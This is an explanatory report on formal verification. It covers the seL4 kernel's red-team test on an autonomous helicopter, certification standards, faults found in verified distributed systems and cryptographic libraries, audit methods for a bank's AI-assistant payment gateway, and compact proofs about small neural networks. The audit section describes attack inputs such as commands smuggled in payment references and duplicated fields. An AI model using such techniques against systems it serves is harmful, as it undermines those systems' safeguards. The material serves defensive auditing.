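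More proof work can therefore remove a restriction, but this one remained for more than 13 years after the original proof. The criticism applies mainly to confidentiality. A developer who needs only integrity can avoid the rules on interrupts and time slots, but is still limited to one processor core and still has the problem of devices that access memory directly.

### A helicopter under attack

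*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes the main test of seL4 in a complete vehicle. The test was part of the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a red team of professional hackers working for DARPA broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

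The helicopter had two main computers. The flight computer flew it, while the mission computer communicated with the ground station and ran equipment such as the camera. The engineers put seL4 on the mission computer and divided its software into compartments. The camera software ran on its own copy of Linux in a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer. A hacker who took over this software would control that copy of Linux but should not be able to reach anything else.

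Hartnett (2016) reports in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed*, a Quanta Magazine article, that the red team began the next test with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system. They had six weeks to get further but couldn't disrupt the helicopter's operation. In February 2017 the program staged an attack during a flight with a safety pilot on board. The attack used rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. The attackers compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

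The test was demanding because the hackers started inside the system and could directly attack the isolation between compartments. But six weeks of failed attacks is still evidence from testing, and a different team might have found an attack that violated one of the proofs' assumptions. The comparison with 2013 also can't show how much the proofs contributed, because the engineers changed the architecture along with the kernel. The same compartments on a good unproved microkernel might have survived too. Heiser reports that at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, DARPA invited people to take over a drone and nobody compromised its seL4-based system.

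### From isolation to a claim about the whole system

The claim that a hijacked camera can't endanger the helicopter needs three premises:

1. If the configuration allows only certain channels between compartments, the kernel blocks all others.
2. The running system's configuration allows only the channels in the design.
3. The trusted components, which receive messages from untrusted ones and can affect the flight, behave safely whatever arrives.

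The conclusion follows only if the designers have also identified every route to harm. For example, the camera might share a power supply with the flight computer, and no theorem about software channels would cover an overload of that supply.

| Part of the argument | On the helicopter | Best available in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel blocks other channels | Partly proved | Proved on some configurations, under the assumptions |
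| The configuration matches the design | Argued, with help from software tools | Proved on one 32-bit Arm board |
| Trusted components behave safely | Mostly argued from tests and review | Proved for a few small components |
| Together these keep the system safe | Argued, then tested by the red team | Argued |

The helicopter's kernel counts as only partly proved because it had to run guest copies of Linux, and no seL4 configuration with hardware support for guests had a security proof at the time. The 64-bit Arm configuration was the first to get one, when Proofcraft completed the integrity proof in 2025.

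For the second premise, developers can use a formal language, capDL, to describe which component holds which capability. A program called the system initialiser reads the description when the machine starts and hands out the capabilities. On the 32-bit Arm board, a proof shows that the result matches the description. People still have to check that the description matches the intended design.

Isolation does not support the third premise. seL4 can ensure that every message from the assistant goes through the bank's gateway, but it will also deliver any payment the gateway approves, so the gateway needs its own proof. Heiser expects such proofs to be practical for small components, because the kernel guarantees their interfaces and developers can verify each one separately. Most components in LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, have fewer than 500 lines of code. Heiser expects the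 verification of LionsOS to be complete in 2027.

Proofs about components depend on their own assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes a project in which the company Galois verified an existing network card driver. Galois worked out how the card behaves from its datasheet and used simplified stand-ins for seL4's system calls. Another speaker at the summit observed that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. If this datasheet was, the proof might not apply to the real card.

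The first premise is especially useful for AI systems because it holds whatever the untrusted compartment contains. The bank could replace its assistant with a new model and keep the evidence about isolation, as long as the channels stayed the same. The engineering company ABB has tried something similar with seL4 for industrial control systems, where it wants to update non-critical software without recertifying the critical functions beside it.

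A verified seL4 configuration uses one processor core, and its proofs don't cover accelerators, so a large AI model would be hard to run on it. The bank would do better to run the gateway on a small separate machine with seL4 and make that machine the only connection between the assistant and the payment system. The safety case would then need evidence about the network cables and passwords as well as the kernel, because a second connection to the payment system would invalidate the argument.

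### What certification standards ask for

EAL7, the highest level of Common Criteria, requires formal descriptions of a product's security policy, functions and design, with formal proofs that they correspond, but it accepts an informal mapping from the design to the code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs & Certification* points out that seL4's proofs extend to the code and sometimes to the machine code.

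However, these requirements all belong to product development, one of the six areas that Common Criteria evaluates. The other five include testing, vulnerability assessment and support over the product's life. The kernel proofs don't supply a record of how a company handles security reports, for example, or the results of an independent laboratory's attempts to break into the finished product.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, is less demanding about proof. It sorts hazards into four levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, according to how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can avoid harm. It recommends formal verification for the top two levels but doesn't require it, and it defines the term loosely enough to include testing against a formal specification. The kernel proofs don't establish how often drivers will face a hazard or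 whether they could brake in time, and the carmaker needs those facts to determine which level applies.

No company appears to have announced a Common Criteria or ISO 26262 certificate for a product built on seL4, and the Foundation names none in its comparison with the standards. NIO, a Chinese carmaker that has sold cars with seL4 since 2024, listed safety certification of its core services as future work that year. In 2026 the company Kry10 presented a safety manual for its seL4-based operating system as a step towards certified products. In aviation, where CompCert has earned credit under DO-178C, the Foundation knows of nobody who has qualified Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used for seL4's proofs.

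Other small operating systems do have certificates. ANSSI (2019) certified ProvenCore, from the French company Prove & Run (now ProvenRun), at EAL7, the highest level of evaluation. The company says that its proof reaches the generated code, so a formally proved system can pass evaluation at that level. L4Re, a microkernel-based system from the German company Kernkonzept, is certified at EAL4 with an added requirement for fixing flaws. BSI's *Cybersecurity Certification EUCC-3087-2026-04-0003* (2026) lists that certificate as valid until April 2031. Common Criteria requires formal methods only from EAL6 upwards. Buyers can therefore choose between a certified kernel without seL4's proofs and seL4 itself, which has no certificate.

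The organisers of a panel at the 2026 seL4 summit blamed the slow progress on a deadlock. Authorities won't require formal verification until the tools and services are mature, they said, but companies won't invest in them until authorities create a market.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full from December 2027, may help to break it. Under an earlier draft of the Act's operating-system standard, the developers of a proved kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors that their proof had already ruled out. Andronick, who has a commercial interest as head of Proofcraft, proposed adding formal verification to the draft. The drafters accepted proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality as ways to reduce security risks, though the standard was not yet final.

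## Finding where verified software has failed

Most of the faults found in CompCert and seL4 were outside the proved code. Outsiders have since searched other verified software, and most of the faults they found were also outside the proved code. They also found wrong specifications, proofs that nobody had run, and a tool that reported success after its prover had crashed. An auditor can check these places first.

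### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system can keep copies of the same data on several servers so that it keeps working when one crashes. The servers have to agree even when messages arrive late, twice or not at all, and the protocols for this are hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They spent more than eight months reading the code and specifications and testing the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and caused disk errors. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it.

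"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs. None were in the protocols, although the researchers had specifically searched for protocol bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools.

One of Verdi's shim-layer bugs let a client put extra commands inside a single request. The server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't check whether a client's data contained any, so if the data included a line break followed by a second command, the server would execute that too. Another bug made Verdi discard its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data.

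IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once. The server filtered out duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness left duplicates to the application. They added a comment to the code to explain this. Someone who used the server for payments and hadn't read the specification closely might have assumed the proof guaranteed that each payment would be made only once.

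The most alarming fault was in IronFleet's build tool. When the prover crashed, the tool reported that every program had passed, including programs that asserted something false. The download included incompatible library files that caused the prover to crash. The tool missed the crash message because it stopped reading the output after a line reporting no errors.

Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each. They warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. Still, eight months of searching the verified systems turned up no protocol bugs, which is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

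### Thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two Rust cryptographic libraries. Cryspen developed both and had proved parts of libcrux correct. Kobeissi runs Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic software. In May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs (Symbolic Software, *hpke-ng*, 2026), so it has an interest in how the two libraries compare. In June, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off called CE Labs, and Kobeissi's paper now uses that name for the developer.

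Nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code. One, which someone else had reported in November 2025, made libcrux produce wrong results on certain processors and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was in a counter in hpke-rs. Each message needs a number that the sender never reuses with the same key, but hpke-rs stored this number in 32 bits. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter silently returned to zero, and with some encryption methods an attacker could then forge messages. Version 0.6.0 fixed the fault, and applications using a fresh setup for every message were never affected, according to RustSec (2026), a database of security advisories for Rust.

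In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen on 12 February, a week after Symbolic Software published its first findings. Bhargavan agreed that verified libraries can have bugs and that reviewing and testing their unverified parts is essential. Bhargavan had introduced the processor-specific bug, which was in a fallback routine that the newer machines used for testing never ran. Bhargavan also pointed out that libcrux was a young, pre-release library, that its documentation listed which modules had proofs, and that Cryspen was making this documentation more precise. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

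Bhargavan also described HACL\*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified code. In nine years they twice found errors in its specifications. More often, users found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the generated code. This is the developers' own account, but it is valuable because the library has been in use for so long. Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern.

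Symbolic Software then looked at the proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports two wrong specifications and a false lemma for ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers below 3,329 into *d* bits and later expands them again. The standard and the specification expanded a compressed number *x* differently, in both cases rounding the result down:

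- Standard: (3329*x* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*
- Specification: (3329*x* + 1664) / 2^*d*

To round a division to the nearest whole number, you add half the divisor first. Compression divides by 3,329, so 1,664 is right there, but someone had used it for expansion as well. With *d* = 1, a compressed 0 should expand to 0, and the specification gives 832. (The post overstates the error slightly when it claims that every input comes out wrong, because with *d* = 11 a 0 still expands to 0.)

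The running code used the correct formula, which disagreed with the specification, so the proof should have failed. The mismatch went undetected because the build settings admitted the relevant module, meaning that the proof tool accepted the module's claims without checking them.

According to the false lemma, a routine that produces 12-bit numbers, from 0 to 4,095, produced only numbers that fit in one bit. The build settings skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated build that turned them back on. Cryspen's status page still listed the module as fully verified, while a comment in the file gave a weaker status. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification again, but this gives little protection if the verification run skips the module.

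Kobeissi's paper also reports a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a signature standard. The error made some assumed facts about processor-specific code unsound. Whether these four findings refute Bhargavan's statement depends on what counts as a bug in verified code. The two ML-KEM specification errors left the running program correct, but they show that the status page, which an auditor would have relied on, was wrong.

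The two sides also disagree about how Cryspen handled the reports. Symbolic Software (2026) complains that Cryspen closed its four proposed fixes and later merged them under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda defended Cryspen's maintainers and doubted Kobeissi's good faith, according to Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports*. Bhargavan conceded that "we did not do great with these advisories", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly favours Kobeissi. This dispute does not affect the technical findings, several of which public advisories have since confirmed.

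Kobeissi uses the thirteen cases to derive five types of failure at the verification boundary and a lightweight method of auditing for them. Kobeissi then compares libcrux with Amazon's partly verified cryptographic library and finds the same types in both. The two projects' developers differed in how systematically they documented the boundary, whether they ran the proofs automatically, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered. Some gaps at the boundary are probably unavoidable, but developers can always disclose them.

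### Gaps in a translation tool

Cryspen's proofs about newer Rust code depend on Hax, a tool that translates Rust into F\*, the language of the proofs. Like a compiler, Hax has to preserve the program's behaviour. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) looked for differences in behaviour between Rust code and its translation, and wrote five demonstration programs that exploit them.

One program prepares a secret signing key in which a certain bit must be 0, but the code mistakenly sets it to 1. The next line uses a Hax command that makes the prover assume the bit is 0 but has no effect when the program runs. This assumption contradicts the code, so anything proved about the rest of the function is vacuous. Ordinary tests also pass, because the faulty key still produces valid signatures.

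Another demonstration uses arithmetic overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the space reserved for it. Overflow stops the program in Hax's translation, but in a normal release build of a Rust program the number silently wraps around, as the counter in hpke-rs did. The proof therefore doesn't cover the wraparound that can happen in the released program.

Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports that F\* fully accepted three of the five programs. The other two failed because of an unrelated limitation in F\*. Kobeissi wrote all five to expose the gaps, so they don't show that any released library contains these faults. The post also says that Hax does verify simpler code. For example, F\* rejected a function with a bounded loop when it broke its stated guarantee.

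Symbolic Software told Hax's maintainers about the findings before publishing them. Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) introduces a new route from Rust to Lean that uses a tool called Aeneas instead of the old translation engine. Symbolic Software had recommended Aeneas's approach for one of the deeper gaps. Proofs made by the old route still depend on the old engine, so an auditor needs to know which route produced a proof.

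### Fuzzing lean-zip

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program in Lean, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how its author had a Claude agent fuzz the program in April 2026, which means running it on huge numbers of distorted inputs to make it fail. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that evidence of verification wouldn't lead the agent to give up.

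Sixteen fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours and found no memory faults in the verified code, but the agent's search found two bugs elsewhere. The ZIP archive reader, which had no theorems proved about it, used the file size stated in an archive without checking it. A 156-byte archive with a stated file size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*, and for the largest possible *n* this sum wrapped around to 23. The program could then write far more data than the reserved space could hold (a heap overflow). Every Lean program that reads files depended on this code. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April.

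The result for the verified code is impressive, but the proofs account for only part of it. Lean's type system prevents most memory faults even without a theorem about compression. The round-trip theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker would send files made some other way.

### Where the faults were

| Place of the fault | IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | libcrux and hpke-rs | lean-zip | Total |
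|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified code beside the proof | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Wrong specification | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| False or unchecked proof | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Runtime | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 2 | 31 |

Fonseca and colleagues count the runtime fault in the distributed systems among their 11 shim-layer bugs. A function generated from proved code ran out of working memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof didn't cover memory use. The table leaves out the Hax demonstrations because Kobeissi built them on purpose.

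None of the 31 faults is a case of code with a completed proof computing the wrong result. This is partly true by definition, because anyone who found such a case would attribute it to the specification, the proof or the tools. But the searches could have found many more faults in specifications, proofs and tools than they did, and about two-thirds of the 31 were in code that nobody had tried to prove correct.

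Claims about the products often went further than the proofs. The clearest example is Cryspen's status page, and another is SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The Ethereum Foundation explains that formal verification of SP1 Hypercube established strong properties for certain parts, and describes further gaps that were discovered only later.

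The table can't give a failure rate. Fonseca and colleagues chose research prototypes, Kobeissi chose one company's products, and the lean-zip test mainly checked for crashes. Nobody has counted the verified programs in which people looked for faults and found none, or measured how hard they looked. The faults also range from a mistaken test to the loss of stored data, so a count of them is a poor measure of harm.

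### Drawing the boundary

An auditor can look for faults in the same places. For the bank's gateway, the auditor would start by listing every file in the released product, including outside libraries and code that runs only on certain processors, along with the compiler, any translation tool and the runtime. The auditor would then mark each item as proved, assumed or unproved.

This information should come from the build settings and the proof files, because documentation can be out of date. The auditor should search them for `sorry` in Lean, `admit` in F\* and their equivalents in other languages, and for settings that switch off checking for whole modules. This search would have shown that the false ML-KEM lemma was unchecked, without anyone needing to understand the mathematics.

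The list of trusted parts can be short even for a large proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of Signal's software. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions. They are about the machine code itself, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the compiler or a tool like Hax.

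### Running the proofs on the released version

Next, the auditor should rebuild the gateway from source on a clean machine, with every proof enabled, and confirm that the result is the program the bank runs. A proof about a separate model of the program isn't enough without evidence that the program matches the model. Category Labs, which is verifying parts of a blockchain called Monad, describes a case in its own work where the implementation had diverged from the proved model.

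A successful run is weak evidence if the tools would report success regardless. Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving the tools something they should reject. The auditor could add a false theorem to the gateway's proofs, or stop the prover halfway through, and check whether the build still reports success. This test would have exposed the fault in IronFleet's build tool within minutes.

The specification needs similar treatment. One method is to run the proof on an old version of the software with a known fault. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) relays a report that the DeepMind team did this with old versions of Signal, and that the proofs failed on the flawed ones. The specification was therefore strong enough to rule out at least those flaws.

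If the gateway has no such history, the auditor can create faults. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of a program and checks whether the program still passes verification. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed on average between 18 and about 8,000 attempts to disable the duplicate filter in a way that still passed. Where a published standard exists, working out a few values by hand takes even less work. For example, expanding a single 0 would have revealed the wrong ML-KEM formula.

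If AI models help review the specification, it's worth using more than one. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software, an audit found 38 problem cases, including two specifications that contradicted each other. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of them and Codex found 30, but only 25 were found by both.

### Attacking the interfaces

The auditor should spend most of the testing effort where verified code meets other code. In the distributed systems, these interfaces were typically only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test the interfaces and the verification tools, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

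The tester would send the gateway the same order twice, cut a message off halfway, put line breaks and commands in the payment reference, and state a length that doesn't match the message. The tester would also restart the machine while the gateway is saving its list of blocked messages. These tests should use the release build on the same type of processor the bank uses, because the counter in hpke-rs wrapped around only in release builds and the libcrux fallback failed only on certain machines.

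Two correct programs can interpret the same message differently. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a false proof that got through where two trusted components read the same text, and recommends testing such components against each other. Suppose an order contains the field "type" twice, first as "enquiry" and then as "payment". If the gateway reads the first and the payment system reads the last, the gateway will correctly classify the message as an enquiry and pass it on, and the payment system will make the payment. The tester should feed thousands of malformed orders to both programs and examine every order that they interpret differently.

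## Proving properties of a neural network from its internals

The proofs described so far are about ordinary software, such as the bank's gateway. The bank's only evidence against data leaks is its report on 20,000 test conversations, because a leak depends on what the AI model writes. Replacing those tests with a proof would require proving something about the model itself, which is a neural network. A network's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts automatically. Large models have billions of weights and no written design that a proof could start from.

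Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained network produce its behaviour. An interpretability proof uses this knowledge to prove a claim about the network, ideally with far less computation than running the network on every input. Researchers have done this for some very small networks.

### The cost of running every input

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 64 possible tokens and 4 positions, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 different inputs, and a computer can run a small network on all of them. With 100,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer will ever be able to run a network on all of those inputs.

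Running the network on every input counts as a proof, usually called brute force. A proof that takes less computation has to cover many inputs in one step, as the sorting proof did for lists of every length.

Sampling also takes little compute and estimates averages well. If the bank picked 20,000 real conversations at random and found no leaks, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one conversation in 6,700 leaks data. But that figure would apply only to conversations like the ones it sampled. A fraudster who finds a message that triggers a leak can send it every day. A proof about all inputs would cover the fraudster's messages too, which is the main reason to want one.

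### A theorem about finding the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested the idea on a task called Max-of-K. The network reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest, so given 17, 52, 8 and 31, it should output 52. Most of the experiments used four numbers, the longest input for which the team could feasibly run brute force as a comparison.

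The networks were tiny transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and each had a single layer and 8,320 weights. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5 percent of the possible inputs. On average, they gave the right answer for 99.92 percent of all inputs.

Each theorem has this form:

the average of *f*(correct answer, network's answer) over the distribution *D* is at least *b*

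*D* is the probability distribution over inputs, and *f* scores each answer. Here *f* was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all inputs were equally likely. A theorem with *b* = 0.95 therefore means the network is right on at least 95 percent of the 16,777,216 inputs. The proofs divide the inputs into groups and bound the accuracy on each group, so Gross and colleagues can also derive bounds for other distributions, including one that an attacker chooses.

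A proof consists of a bounding program and a general argument. The program calculates a number from a network's weights, and the argument shows that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network's weights gives the value of *b* in the theorem for that network. The record of that run is much longer than the general argument, so the team measured a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic in the run.

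Because the argument holds for any weights, a wrong account of how the network works can at worst lead to a program that calculates a disappointingly low number, not to a false theorem. The account therefore stays outside the trusted base, and the auditor needn't trust whoever supplied it, as with proof-carrying code.

### What the network does with the numbers

An attention head is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. In these networks, the single head assigns each of the four numbers a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted average. The network then scores every possible answer and outputs the highest-scoring one.

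Three parts contribute to the scores:

scores = attention shares × output circuit + direct path

The attention circuit determines how much attention the head gives each number in the input. The output circuit determines how much each number adds to the score of each possible answer. The direct path lets the last number in the sequence affect the scores without passing through the head.

Gross and colleagues studied one network closely and then confirmed in all 151 that the networks work as follows. The attention circuit gives each number about 3.4 times the share of the number just below it. If the two largest numbers are 52 and 51, then 52 gets about 77 percent of the attention, and if they are 52 and 31, then 52 gets nearly all of the attention. The output circuit copies, so a 52 in the input raises the score of the answer 52 more than the score of any other answer. Copying is unreliable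 only for the numbers from 0 to about 6, and fewer than one sequence in 5,000 consists entirely of these. The direct path and the order of the numbers have little effect.

### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The team turned this account into 102 ways of proving a bound and ran each on all 151 networks. The table gives the average results for brute force and three others. The last column estimates how many free numbers the computer must fill in for each proof because the account doesn't explain them.

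| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The cubic proof is named for the amount of computation it needs, which grows with the cube of the number of tokens. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Instead of 17, 52, 8, 31, for example, it checks simpler sequences such as 17, 52, 17, 31 and 8, 52, 8, 31. If the network gets all the related simple sequences right, it also gets the original right, because the head passes on an average, and a mixture of 17s and 8s can't cause a larger error than the worse of the two would alone.

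The full argument is more complicated because the attention shares also depend on the numbers. If the proof allowed any shares, it would have to cover a head that gives 52 no attention, and would then show only that the accuracy is at least 0 percent. Gross and colleagues had to find a set of possible shares that was small enough to give a useful bound and simple enough to search.

There are 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose the three numbers, and the proof assumes the least favourable order for each. It also calculates the effect of each circuit once and reuses the results. Together these steps cut the arithmetic by a factor of about four million.

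The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers. They use the finding that the network's attention to a number rises steadily with the number's size, whatever the last number in the sequence is. If the largest number is 52, a proof might group all the numbers up to 47 and assume that each does as much harm as the worst of them. It counts sequences in which another number is close to the largest as wrong, without examining them. The network gets most of those right, so the proved accuracy is well below the true accuracy.

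The averaging trick reduces a common source of imprecision in such proofs. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to the score when the largest number is odd and nothing when it is even, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10. But a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can only guarantee a total of at least 0, because it ignores that the number can't be both odd and even. The trick moves the predictable part of one contribution into the other before taking the worst cases. It doubled the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof could establish, with almost no extra computation.

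Compared with brute force, the proofs save the most computation on long inputs. For Max-of-20, brute force would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4 percent. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5 percent.

Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds on accuracy. The sub-cubic proof shows only that a network with 99.92 percent accuracy is right at least 70 percent of the time. The difference of about 30 points comes from gaps in the explanation of how the network works, since the network itself makes hardly any mistakes.

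Better explanations seem to help, since among proofs of the same type, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the account of attention more closely. In the clearest case, this fit explained about 41 percent of the variation between networks, leaving more than half unexplained. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, because a good explanation should give both a short proof and a tight bound. Gross and colleagues also describe their approach as a measure of understanding and don't claim to have solved the problem of explaining large models.

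### Written arguments and numerical code

None of these proofs is yet a certificate that an auditor can run through a checker. The paper presents the general arguments as ordinary mathematics for people to read. Ordinary numerical code calculated the bounds, and the paper doesn't include records of those runs. The code also rounds its results, although the arguments are about exact numbers, and the team left that gap to later work.

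Someone could turn this material into a certificate. Gross and colleagues note that a conventional proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL, which seL4's developers used, should be adequate. The general argument would probably be the easier part, because one formal proof of it would cover every network of the same design. The numerical run is different for each network, and a proof assistant does arithmetic much more slowly than ordinary code. It might manage two million operations but not 141 trillion. Short proofs therefore matter more for certificates than the running times in the paper suggest.

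Until then, an auditor would have to read the argument, check the code for mistakes and rerun it. The argument and code are still stronger evidence than test results alone, because the code needs to be right only once and the conclusion covers every input.

### Small errors with no pattern

The main obstacle to larger proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. A description of the main pattern in part of a network differs slightly from the actual weights. These small differences have no usable pattern and mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof can't assume that they do. Unless it calculates their combined effect exactly, it has to allow for the worst possible effect.

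Suppose a network has 10,000 such leftovers, and each raises or lowers the score of a wrong answer by 0.001. Their total effect will usually be around 0.1 if their directions are random, but 10 if they all push the same way. When the right answer scores 5 higher than the wrong one, the leftovers are harmless in practice, but a proof that assumes the worst case can't show that the network answers correctly.

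This happened even in the Max-of-K networks. Their attention circuit is the product of several tables of numbers. One simple pattern describes the product very well and is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. To save arithmetic, the team tried to simplify each table separately before multiplying. Each table's error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound was useless.

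Deep networks make this worse because each layer works on the output of the one before. If the worst-case error doubled at each layer, it would grow by a factor of about 10²⁴ over 80 layers. Researchers can avoid this growth where they understand why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect, based on one-layer networks, that in many cases no short explanation exists. If they are right, better interpretability tools won't be enough to produce short proofs about large models.

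### Later work on group operations

Full-size transformers alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptrons, which the Max-of-K networks lacked. Gross and colleagues planned to include these layers next, in networks that learn to add hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Clock addition is a group operation, as is combining two shuffles of a pack of cards into the single shuffle that has the same effect.

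*Evaluating Explanations* lists two later papers that use compact proofs, by Wilson Wu and colleagues in 2024 and by Louis Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. Wu's team studied networks that perform group operations, which have very few inputs. For example, five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, so a network that combines two shuffles has only 14,400 possible inputs, and a laptop can test them all. A short proof about such a network can test whether people understand it, but it adds little assurance beyond what testing every input provides.

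### Circuits that provably agree with the network

Another line of research starts from neural network verifiers. A verifier takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, and tries to prove that no permitted input leads to an unsafe output. It can handle continuous inputs, such as the brightness of a pixel, which have infinitely many possible values and so can't be tested one by one.

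Many networks are built from a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a network might compute ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1, with any output above 1.5 counted as unsafe. Each term can be as large as 1, so a quick estimate gives a maximum of 2, which is too high to prove the network safe. If the verifier checks positive and negative *x* separately, one of the terms is zero in each case, so the output never exceeds 1 and the network is safe. Splitting into cases gives exact answers for networks like this, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU, so practical verifiers combine splitting with estimates.

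Most verification of this kind has been about local robustness, for example that small changes to one photograph won't change how a network classifies it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers to check explanations instead. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that is said to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network and comparing outputs on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues want a guarantee for every input in a region:

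for every input *z* in the region, the outputs of the circuit and the full network differ by at most *δ*

The region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1 percent in each pixel. Verifiers work on a single network, so Hadad and colleagues use a paired encoding that combines the circuit and the full network into one larger network. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. In the copy, they hold the parts outside the circuit at fixed values. The verifier can then search for an input that makes the two sets of outputs differ by more than *δ*.

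The remaining question is which fixed values to give the missing parts, a substitution researchers call patching. Setting them all to zero is common but arbitrary, because they might never all be zero in normal use. Averages and samples are more realistic but still cover only a few possibilities. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer a further guarantee that covers every value the missing parts can take while the full network processes any input in the region. Whatever those values are, the circuit gives nearly the same output on chosen reference inputs. To check this, the encoding gives the full network and the copy different inputs and passes the values of the missing parts from the network to the copy. One query can cover both guarantees.

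The team tested its method with α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on image-recognition networks that are common benchmarks in verification research. The new circuits had much stronger guarantees than circuits found by sampling. Infinitesimal changes to the input were enough to make the sampled circuits disagree with the network. A safety case that relies on a circuit tested only on examples may have the same weakness.

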